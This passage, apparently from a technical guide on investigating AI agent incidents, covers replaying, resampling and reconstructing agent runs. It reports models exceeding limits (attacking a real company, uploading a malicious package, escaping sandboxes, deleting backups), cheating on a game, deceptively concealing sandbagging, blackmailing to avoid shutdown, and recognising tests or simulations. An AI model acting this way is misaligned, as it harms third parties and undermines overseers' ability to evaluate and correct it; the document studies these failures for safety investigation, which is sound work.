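A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the shared beginning of a run followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Each aid the researchers tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

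A simulated ending that looks real can still lack the condition that caused the failure. In the disk-switching version of the deleted backups, a simulator might return a believable listing that shows the backups folder at its normal size. The original run protects against this only while the agent makes the same calls as before, and the researchers note that it helps less when a new model takes a very different path. Comparing behavior in simulated and real runs gives stronger evidence than the judge's verdict. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own coding runs with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behavior were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates.

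### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also behave well on a rerun because it can tell it is being tested. To look for signs of this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model to label conversations as real use or a test. They also monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen.

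| Sign of recognition | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, labels it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations they labeled as tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

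These figures make regenerated conversations look much better than traditional tests, but they don't establish that the model behaves as it would in real use. The same method underestimated GPT-5.4's calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The figures also describe single responses in ChatGPT, whereas an agent that works for hours has many more chances to notice something artificial. A low rate of mentions is also weak evidence. In the "Lying Devin" tests, the copies labeled every run a test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning never mentioned a test. The model may not have considered the question, or it may have recognized the test without writing that down.

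Poorly restored tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reply to a reader on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last looked at it. The reply suggests that this is why such mentions were rarer in the simulation than in real use. A rerun that restores the transcript but not the files creates this kind of mismatch.

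In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite mistake by calling the real internet a simulation. If the exercise were rerun in a sealed copy, that claim would be true. When Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version, they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

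### Checking whether a rerun matched

The questions below should be answered from the records of both runs. If the records don't settle a question, the answer should be "unknown" rather than "yes". Before the transcript review in July 2026, Anthropic and its partner would have said that their exercises had no internet access.

1. Did the agent reach the step where it originally failed? Reruns that took another path say little about that step. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, 118 of the 2,100 runs never met the planned fault, because the agent did not make the call that would have triggered it.
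2. Did every tool return the same result up to that step? Compare row counts and file sizes as well as error messages.
3. Did the files and databases start in their state from before the incident? A copy made afterwards includes the damage.
4. Did the date, the time of day and the length of any pauses match?
5. Could the agent reach the same network addresses with the same permissions, and did the services behind them respond in the same way?
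6. Were the same other agents, programs and people active on the system?
7. Did the agent start with the notes it had then, rather than today's notes or none?
8. Did the harness compact the context at the same points, and did the summaries contain the same instructions?
9. Did the rerun use the same build of the harness and the same route to the model as the original? An internal version may have different experiments switched on.
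10. Can a separate copy of the model tell which of the two transcripts comes from a test? If it can, the agent may have been able to tell as well.

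## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

Most of the conditions a rerun has to match are lost once the original run ends. The harness discards the context it built for the model, other programs change the files, and the provider may update its servers. Investigators can later study only what somebody saved at the time. Every run has to be recorded, because nobody knows in advance which one will go wrong.

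### What to capture

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies what information would confirm or rule out each possible cause of an incident. It recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, because the fault may lie outside the model. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug unfixed because its harness did not pass on all the error messages.

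The table applies their list to the agent that frees disk space, with some additions.

| What to record | Level of detail | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The exact text sent to the model at each step, after the harness has added, cut or summarized anything | Could the model still read the instruction to spare backups? |
| Versions | The most specific model name, plus the versions of the harness, prompts and tools | What changed between the incident and the rerun? |
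| Sampling settings | The settings requested and those actually sent | Did the model run at the temperature the team believes it did? |
| Model outputs | Reasoning, text and tool calls, before the harness processes them | Did the model write the harmful command, or did the harness mangle it? |
| Tool results | The raw result and any error, before the harness shortens them | Was the folder listing complete and current? |
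| Order of events | A time and a sequence number for every event, across all agents | Did the backups arrive before or after the agent looked? |
| Environment | Files, databases and accounts before, during and after the run | What should a rerun start from? |

The advice to save both versions of the sampling settings comes from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). The model's name can be as unreliable as a setting. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent all their requests to a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" but had no record confirming which company ran it or which revision was on the server, so they did not treat the name as a guarantee of reproducibility.

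Some teams save a hash of a file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) attaches a "freeze record" to each reported run, which includes a hash of the prompt template and an identifier for the software environment. An investigator can use a hash to detect that a prompt has changed but can't recover the old prompt from it, so they need the file as well.

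Saving the whole environment at every step is often impractical, but investigators can instead save the starting state and every command, then rerun the commands in a fresh copy. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) rebuilt 708 partial runs of coding agents this way. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% ended with the same return code, the number that indicates success or failure. But matching return codes are a fairly weak check, because a folder listing succeeds whether or not the backups are in the folder. The method also works much better for self-contained coding tasks than for a company server where other programs are writing files.

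### Privacy, storage and deletion

A complete record contains everything the agent read, which may include customers' emails and passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact model version and harmless settings such as the temperature. The developer would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request.

Developers also have to decide how long to keep logs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible. The paper proposes keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins.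 The initial period would be longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend money.

Short retention periods are especially a problem for rare failures, because people may take months to notice them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine during a run in January 2026, and Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July. Under a 30-day limit, the record of that run would have been deleted by early March. The run was a test, so customer privacy was not a reason to delete the record.

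Redaction can destroy evidence too. Replacing a password with a placeholder is usually harmless, but replacing the folder name "smith-backups" with "[customer]" removes the word "backups", which should have warned the model. Some recording tools redact data before saving it, which limits the damage from a leak but makes it impossible to recover the context the model actually had.

Storage is easier to manage, at least for text. If each of 400 steps adds 500 tokens and the harness condenses nothing, saving the full context at every step means storing 40 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing each piece of text only once takes 0.8 megabytes, plus space for a list of the pieces that made up the context at each step.

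### Feeding the record back

Programmers had this problem long before there were AI agents. They call a bug that goes away when someone tries to study it a "heisenbug". One remedy is to record a program's inputs and run it again on the recording. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger developed at Mozilla for its Firefox browser. It records everything that enters the program from outside, such as the contents of files and the timing of interruptions. During a replay, rr gives the program the recorded contents instead of opening the files again. Recording and replay slow a program down by less than a factor of two if it does little work in parallel.

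To replay an agent's run, the harness is re-executed, and the model is treated as one of its outside sources of input. The procedure has five steps.

1. List every point at which the harness receives something it can't work out for itself: a model output, a tool result, the time, a random number, a message from another agent.
2. Put a small piece of code at each of these points. During the real run it passes requests on as usual, and saves each request with its answer and its place in the order of events.
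3. To replay the run, restart the harness from its saved initial state with the same code and settings.
4. Each time the harness makes a request, compare it with the recorded one. If they match, return the recorded answer without calling the model or the tool.
5. At the first mismatch, stop and report it.

In the comparison in step 4, returning answers strictly in their original order fails if new code reads two documents in the opposite order, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out. The agent gets the wrong document even though the order of reading makes no difference. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that instead finds each recorded model response by a hash of the whole request. Looking up tool results only by the content of the request can also return the wrong result, because an agent may list the same folder twice and get different results from identical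 requests.

*The Log is the Agent* also distinguishes a permissive replay from a strict one. If part of the harness reads the clock without recording the time, the run can pass the permissive replay but will fail the strict one, which identifies the event responsible.

Step 2 can be done without changing the agent. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that places a proxy between the agent and the network and records all the traffic. Developers only have to start their agent through agrepl, according to the tool's web page (Taiwrash, *agrepl*). In 250 replays across five workloads, with no outside connection, agrepl reproduced every recording. The median step took 98.3% less time because a lookup replaced a network call.

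A network proxy can't intercept what happens inside the machine. If the disk-cleaning agent lists a local folder, the listing passes through the proxy only as part of the next request to the model. On replay, the harness would read the folder as it is now and send a different request.

### Four conditions for a faithful replay

SymTrace, the system that Luan and colleagues built, follows these steps for teams of agents. Its guarantee depends on four conditions:

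1. The task, the starting state, the code and the configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. The harness is deterministic on the inside, so that the same state and the same inputs always lead to the same next state.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The software returns a recorded result only after checking that the request has the same content and the same place in the order. It also checks each restored step against a hash of the original.

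The model and the outside services don't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls them. Condition 3 is the hardest to verify, because the record doesn't show when an input is missing. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts inputs into those that software can recompute, those it can restore from a saved copy, and those that nobody captured. No replay can cover the third kind.

A replay also doesn't repeat what the agent did to the outside world. If the agent moved 50 files to another server, the replay returns the recorded answer "50 files moved" without moving any files. This doesn't matter as long as every later answer comes from the record too. If a later step runs live and needs those files, somebody has to put them on that server first.

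Luan and colleagues used 536 failed runs on web tasks to measure how much a recording helps to reproduce a failure. The same failure came back in 67.97% of attempts when they restarted the task from the beginning, and in 80.78% when they restored the recorded steps up to the failure and let the agents continue live from there. In 71% of cases, they had only two or three steps to restore. With at least nine, the advantage over a full restart grew to 25.69 percentage points. These failures were already common, so the percentages don't apply to rare ones. Even when the recorded steps were restored perfectly, the live part could go differently. In one case, Wikipedia responded normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error in the replay.

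### State that nobody recorded

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how faithfully old recorded runs can be replayed. They re-executed the agents' recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of GPT-4o agents using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that includes phone, email and payment. A run passed only if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original in both of two replays.

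With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 passed. The difference came largely from logins. AppWorld uses random numbers to create the token that proves a user has logged in, so the printed tokens changed. All 41 runs with at most one login passed either way. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one passed without the resets and 27 passed with them.

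Most of these mismatches had no effect on the final data. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the numbers were 66 and 70. This looser check may be enough for finding out which records the agent changed, but it is less suitable for restoring a situation from which a live model will continue, because the model may respond to the changed text.

In one run, even the strict check missed that the replays with and without the resets had left their random number generators in different states. Both replays passed every test and had identical database rows. The same password-reset request then got the same reply in both but wrote different data, and the login tokens also differed. In one replay, the current token happened to match an earlier one, so logging out canceled both, and the app refused a later request that it accepted in the other replay.

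When Liu and Lu saved the AppWorld databases after grading, ten of the 68 good replays appeared to be wrong. The grading program, called the test oracle, had redirected the export to other databases, and all ten matched when Liu and Lu exported from the original ones. An investigator should therefore save a system's state before running any checks on it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar gap in snapshots of a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving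 that position removed every difference.

Agreement between replays is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful to the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure and publish how often a restored run agrees with the original. Comparing final scores would not have revealed the differences in this experiment, because the scores were the same throughout. A fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change a model's behavior.

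### A folder that looked empty

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has to list the folders again just before it deletes anything. To save time, its harness reuses any listing less than ten minutes old.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent lists the folders, and "staging" is empty |
| 02:04 | A backup program moves 3,412 customer files into "staging" |
| 02:06 | The agent lists the folders again, and the harness returns the listing from 02:00 |
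| 02:07 | The agent deletes "staging" |

The next night the backup program starts an hour later, and the rerun is clean.

A basic log records the agent's commands, their times and whether they succeeded. From it, the engineers can see that the agent checked the folders and then deleted one. The backup program's own log shows that this folder had been full for three minutes, so they would probably conclude that the model ignored what it had read. If the agent's log also includes the raw tool results, they will find that both listings showed the folder as empty and that the model's decision made sense. They still won't know why the second listing was wrong.

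To replay the run, the engineers restart the harness and feed it the recorded model outputs, disk results and clock readings. They pause at the second listing and find that the harness never sent the command to the disk and instead reused a listing from six minutes earlier. They can find this only if the recorder captured what passed between the harness and the disk. If it had saved only the result of the harness's listing function, the replay would return the old listing without running the code that chose it.

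The engineers then change the delete tool so that it counts the files itself and deletes a folder only if it is empty. They test the change with a partly live replay, on a copy of the disk as it was at 02:07. The model's outputs come from the record, but the tool actually runs. The old tool deletes the copied files in this test, and the new one does not.

The engineers might prefer to stop reusing old listings. A partly live replay can confirm that the second listing now shows 3,412 files. But the model issued the recorded delete command after seeing an empty folder, so replaying that command after the new listing would create a run that never happened. To find out what the model does with the correct listing, the engineers have to let it generate new responses from that point.

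A record can quickly become invalid once part of the run changes. When Gonuguntla replaced the model early in a coding run, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. In those cases, the later tool results in the record came from commands that the new model had not given.

### From an incident to a regression test

Software teams run regression tests after every change to check that old faults have not returned. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, make such tests from recorded incidents by partly live replay, which they call cut-point replay. In their system, developers mark each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle records the inputs and outputs at each place, and a test can run any of these steps live and take the rest from the record.

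Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file. In another, a user wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed once the tool had a suitable safeguard. A test that takes every result from the record never runs the tool, so it returns the old unsafe result even after someone has fixed the code.

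To see what else the tests would catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the safeguarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Their tests detected 51 of the changes, and the tests that took everything from the record detected none. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference with the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of these let the recorded unsafe action through.

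Each recording tests only one input, which is why the 110 changes were undetectable. In the folder example, the test would show that the new tool protects 3,412 ordinary files, but not what the tool does with a folder that contains only hidden files.

Recording adds little overhead. Chronicle adds a median of 23 microseconds each time the agent passes a marked place, and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. With a small real model on a laptop, the effect on speed was too small to detect. Chawla and Koul also replayed all six incidents 20 times and found no differences. But the six agents use a simulated model that always gives the same answers, so this confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would capture a real incident completely. Each incident also has only three steps and no loops. Chronicle doesn't yet handle tool calls that run in parallel, and it can miss a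 change in the order of steps if their number stays the same. A live step that deletes files needs a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), or the test will repeat the damage.

### What fixed outputs leave open

In the folder example, the fault was in the harness, and the engineers could find it by replaying the run. If the listing had been correct and the model had deleted the folder anyway, they could still use a replay to test a tool that refuses the command. But the replay would not show whether the model had a 90% chance of writing that command or a one-in-a-million chance.

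The action-match rate in Shah's Causal Agent Replay is the share of recorded actions that the model chooses again. It depends on new model outputs, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah gives no figure for it. The demonstrations also use mock tools with no real side effects.

A replay can have a high action-match rate without reproducing the misbehavior. If a model chose the recorded action again at 188 of 200 steps, the rate would be 94%, but the delete command could be among the 12 actions that changed. Even if the model issued the delete command again, that would be only one new sample at that step, which is far too few to estimate the command's probability.

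## Resampling the recorded moment and reconstructing the situation

By resampling from the recorded moment, the engineers can estimate how likely the disk-cleaning agent was to delete the backups and find out which parts of its context made that more likely. They can then reconstruct the situation to see whether the failure extends beyond that one transcript.

### The procedure

Investigators could run a resampling experiment if, for example, the agent had read an old note describing the folder "staging-b" as temporary and later deleted the folder with the backups inside.

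1. Choose a decision point, such as the step just before the delete command.
2. Restore the transcript up to that point, including any summaries, so that the model has the context it had then.
3. Let the model continue many times with different seeds. Each continuation can stop after the next action, or go on for a fixed number of steps with tool results from a copy of the system or a simulation.
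4. Have a grader label each continuation, using a definition of the behavior written beforehand.
5. Change one element of the transcript, such as the note, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat them again with a change that should make no difference.

The results might look like this:

| Transcript | Continuations that delete the backups |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Note about "staging-b" removed | 2 of 200 (1%) |
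| Unrelated note removed | 28 of 200 (14%) |

Here the note accounts for nearly all the deletions from that point. The last row shows that not just any change to the transcript would have had the same effect. The engineers also need enough continuations. If removing the note had reduced deletions only from 15% to 10%, that 5-point drop could easily have been due to chance, because its margin of error would have been about 6.5 percentage points.

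As with the two Django runs, one pair of continuations can't show what a single choice caused. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) includes the same warning about its own examples.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the control into their measure. They restore a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replace one of the agent's actions, and let the agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action put back, which they call a placebo:

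effect of the new action = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

The subtraction removes successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try. Canale and Soulis chose failures that kept recurring, and the agents recovered on their own in only 3.5% of continuations on average. When a failure is rare, the agent would nearly always succeed if rerun from an early step, even with its original action, so five continuations could not show that a change had helped.

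### Which step to resample from

The harmful command often comes after the decision that led to it. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to comply, and calls the refund tool one step later. Resampling only the tool call would miss the decision.

Starting earlier creates another problem, because the agent then makes every later choice again. An irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the agent gets a second chance at the important one. Shah proposes looking for the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Suppose 1% of continuations delete the backups if they start before the agent reads the note, 15% if they start just before it writes its cleanup plan, and all of them if they start after the plan. Writing the plan is then the last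 such step, and the one that committed the agent to deleting the backups.

Some failures happen only when two things go wrong, such as a bad plan and a skipped check. If the engineers hold the bad plan fixed, the skipped check looks fully responsible, and vice versa. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over many combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. On an artificial run built so that two steps were equally responsible, this method gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45.

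The step that commits a model to misbehaving may come very early and look harmless. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson gave models a guessing game in which the answers to their guesses were wrong 30% of the time. The game's code showed which file held the secret number, and Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading that file in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue. Although that paragraph only restated the task and its rules, the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations (86%).

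The model cheated in 6% of runs from the start of the task, but in 86% of continuations from the end of that paragraph. If similar openings also lead to cheating 86% of the time, they can make up at most about 7% of runs, because otherwise the overall rate would be higher than 6%. This is only a rough estimate, since it relies on a single paragraph and 29 continuations.

Aditya and Gerson suspect that the model is more likely to cheat when it begins by reasoning about the rules and the grading than when it begins by working on the problem. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, did cheat more often in runs with more reasoning about the rules and the grading. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not isolate which words in the paragraph had the effect.

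### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Anthropic used resampling on three of its four cybersecurity incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The researchers edited the transcript to add either a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, or a note from the operator prohibiting access.

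| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per row, in which case 69% and 67% differ by a single continuation. The model's reasoning had already described the company as real, so more evidence of that added no new information. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a large effect. With the banner, most of the remaining actions were harmless reads such as browsing public pages.

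The situation was unusual, but the model's response to it was probably not a one-off. From the recorded moment, with nothing changed, the model acted against the company in about two out of three continuations, and it questioned whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of them.

### How often the research model would have stopped

The internal research model ended its run by recognizing a real company and leaving it alone. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. The researchers then changed the evidence in the transcript, or started the model's reasoning with a sentence they had written.

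| Change | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | 100% |

In this incident, the model's usual response was to attack, and the reassuring ending in the transcript was rare. Someone who read only the transcript would have concluded that the model stops once it recognizes a real victim.

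The neutral statement serves as a control. It should have made no difference, but the model stopped 14% of the time with it and 5.5% with no change, so the other two statements should be compared with the 14%. Asserting that the target is real still raised the rate from 14% to 100%. But the researchers supplied that conclusion themselves, so the 100% shows what the model does once it has reached the conclusion, not how often it would reach it. When they resampled the earlier stretch in which the model tested whether the internet was real, the model concluded that it was a simulation 75% of the time.

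A chance of 5.5% per ten actions may sound as though the model would hardly ever stop, but the run could have gone on for hundreds of actions. If each window of ten actions gives the model a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, then

chance of having stopped after n windows = 1 − (1 − 0.055)^n

This passes one half after about 12 windows, or 120 actions. At the opposite extreme, the windows are completely correlated, so 5.5% of continuations stop straight away and the rest never stop.

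| Further actions | Stopped, if windows are independent | Stopped, if windows are completely correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 49% | 5.5% |
| 250 | 76% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94% | 5.5% |

Anthropic does not know whether the windows are closer to independent or completely correlated. Longer continuations could help settle this, because after 100 actions about 43% would have stopped if the windows were independent, compared with 5.5% if they were completely correlated. The independent case also assumes that later windows contain equally good evidence that the company is real. The model never stopped when the company looked fictitious, so a stretch of work without such evidence might add almost nothing to the chance of stopping.

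The model was much more likely to stop when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It stopped within four turns in every continuation from the point where its target disappeared. It stopped within ten turns in 40% of continuations from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

### Beliefs that changed without the behavior

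The researchers resampled Claude Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading its malicious package, adding technical signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

A blunter message, one line in a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet, did change the model's behavior. The model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Anthropic reads this as a sign that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. It also means that investigators can't rely on a change in a model's stated beliefs instead of measuring its behavior.

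### The influence of earlier actions

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going largely because it was already doing so. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns followed the reminder.

| Model turns after the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
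| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Distance alone is a poor explanation, because three turns are very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original transcript, they showed the model ignoring an instruction it had just received, which may have made it more likely to ignore the instruction again. Letting the model write those turns itself after reading the reminder would separate this effect from that of distance.

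The same issue affects every resampling experiment on an incident, because the restored transcript contains the model's earlier misbehavior and the model may be continuing that pattern rather than making a new choice. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In each of 100 short scenarios, the model was shown three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it, and had to choose between two safe next steps and two harmful ones.

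With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful step. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The same sentence had little effect when the actions in the history were all safe, and none of the 17 models tested then chose a harmful step in more than 8% of scenarios.

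Some models continued even under the neutral instructions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview choosing a harmful step in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. The harmless histories were tested only with the consistency sentence, so it is also unclear how much of the neutral rate is due to the history. The models made a single choice with their reasoning switched off where possible, which is very different from an agent working for many hours. Even so, the results are a reason to check an incident's context for anything similar to the consistency sentence, such as an instruction to follow the existing plan.

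A model may also be influenced by actions it only believes it took. Aditya and Gerson had DeepSeek R1 take a simple mathematics test and find a note from a supposed earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 denied it in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead.

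Investigators can reduce the problem by resampling from before the first harmful action. Anthropic resampled the Mythos 5 transcript from a point where the model was still only exploring what it could reach. Between about 74% and 89% of continuations went outside the exercise, depending on the evidence shown, so earlier harmful actions can't explain why the model did so.

### Simulated tools and mistaken graders

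Starting earlier makes each continuation longer, and the recorded tool results soon stop applying. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested this with agents that browse websites by removing the action an agent had originally chosen and letting it continue. At the next step, the new run and the original chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the two runs were already on substantially different pages.

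For continuations of several turns, Anthropic therefore had a Claude model invent the tool results. Invented results can subtly bias the experiment. The research model had treated a 0.155-second reply as evidence of a simulation because it seemed too fast for a real connection, and a simulator that gets such a detail wrong could lead the model to the same conclusion. Stopping after one action avoids this problem but can't show whether the model would have changed course two steps later.

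Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic could not check every label by hand, and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. If a grader misses a fifth of the attacks in both conditions, a real fall from 69% to 23% is measured as a fall from 55% to 18%, which supports the same conclusion. The comparison is less reliable if the edit changes how the model justifies its actions, because the justification may affect the grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

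### Building a similar situation

A reconstruction avoids inherited misbehavior because the model starts the task from the beginning. Anthropic used an automated auditor to build the situations. The auditor is a model that invents a scenario, simulates the systems and people in it, and tries to bring out bad behavior. One scenario was a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, on a simulated internet.

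Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The five other models tested ranged from 12% to 39%. "Severely harmful" covered faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, so the 82% does not measure how often Mythos 5 would upload a malicious package.

Mythos 5's upload happened in one real run, but the reconstruction suggests that the model usually responded with similarly severe conduct when it could not solve an exercise within the rules. An event seen once can therefore be a common response to a rare situation. Ordinary exercises would not have revealed this pattern, because they can be solved within the rules.

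The 82% is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because the auditor was looking for failures. A fixed environment would probably produce a lower rate, as Anthropic acknowledges. The auditor's approach also affects how the models rank, so small differences, such as the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, mean little. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is much harder to explain by the auditor's approach.

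The objection that the models were right to think they were in a simulation is harder to answer. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but assumed that the people it met were bots or actors. It did not state in any of the harmful runs that both were real. A well-behaved model might reasonably take liberties in a setting it correctly identified as fake, although Anthropic considers even that inference worrying in a model that can't reliably tell real settings from fake ones.

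The resampling experiments help here because they start from a transcript of the real internet. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it went ahead in about 45% of continuations, even when nearly all of them acknowledged that the target might be real. The restored transcript keeps the world mostly real, but the model inherits earlier actions, which doesn't happen in the artificial world of the reconstruction. Since Mythos 5 behaved badly in both, neither the inherited actions nor the artificial world can easily explain the whole result.

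Anthropic also tested whether the behavior occurred outside hacking exercises. In ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not complete from inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A third scenario was a simplified version of an attack from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. To obtain the flag, a model had to take over a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use a leaked access token to read private data. None of the eight production models did this in any run, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did it in 38% of runs.

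That trained version makes the zeros more informative because it shows that the scenario could bring out the attack. But all the models were Anthropic's, so their good behavior doesn't show how the OpenAI system in the original incident would respond to the same situation again. The researchers also simplified the attack and may have removed a condition that mattered.

### Whether a stated reason caused the action

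An agent's written reasoning often contains an explanation for what it did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to check whether such explanations were the actual motive. They gave four reasoning models a fictional office job in which each learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

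Deleting a sentence is a poor test of its influence because models often write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, then compared the outcomes. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which a model formed a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

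A transcript in which an agent writes "I must avoid being shut down" before doing damage is therefore weak evidence that it acted for that reason. Macar and colleagues measured the effects of text, so their results don't rule that reason out. Something similar to self-preservation could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning.

In other cases, the stated reason did matter. DeepSeek R1 often justified concealing the easy test questions by writing that it and the earlier copy were the same model. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly resampled its reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier copy, its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

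The source of a replacement sentence also matters. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting doubts or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other models or other runs had almost no effect. When they used sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point, some eliminated the blackmail entirely. If an investigator inserts a handwritten thought and sees no change, the thought may still be relevant, because the sentence may have had no effect only because it didn't fit the model's reasoning.

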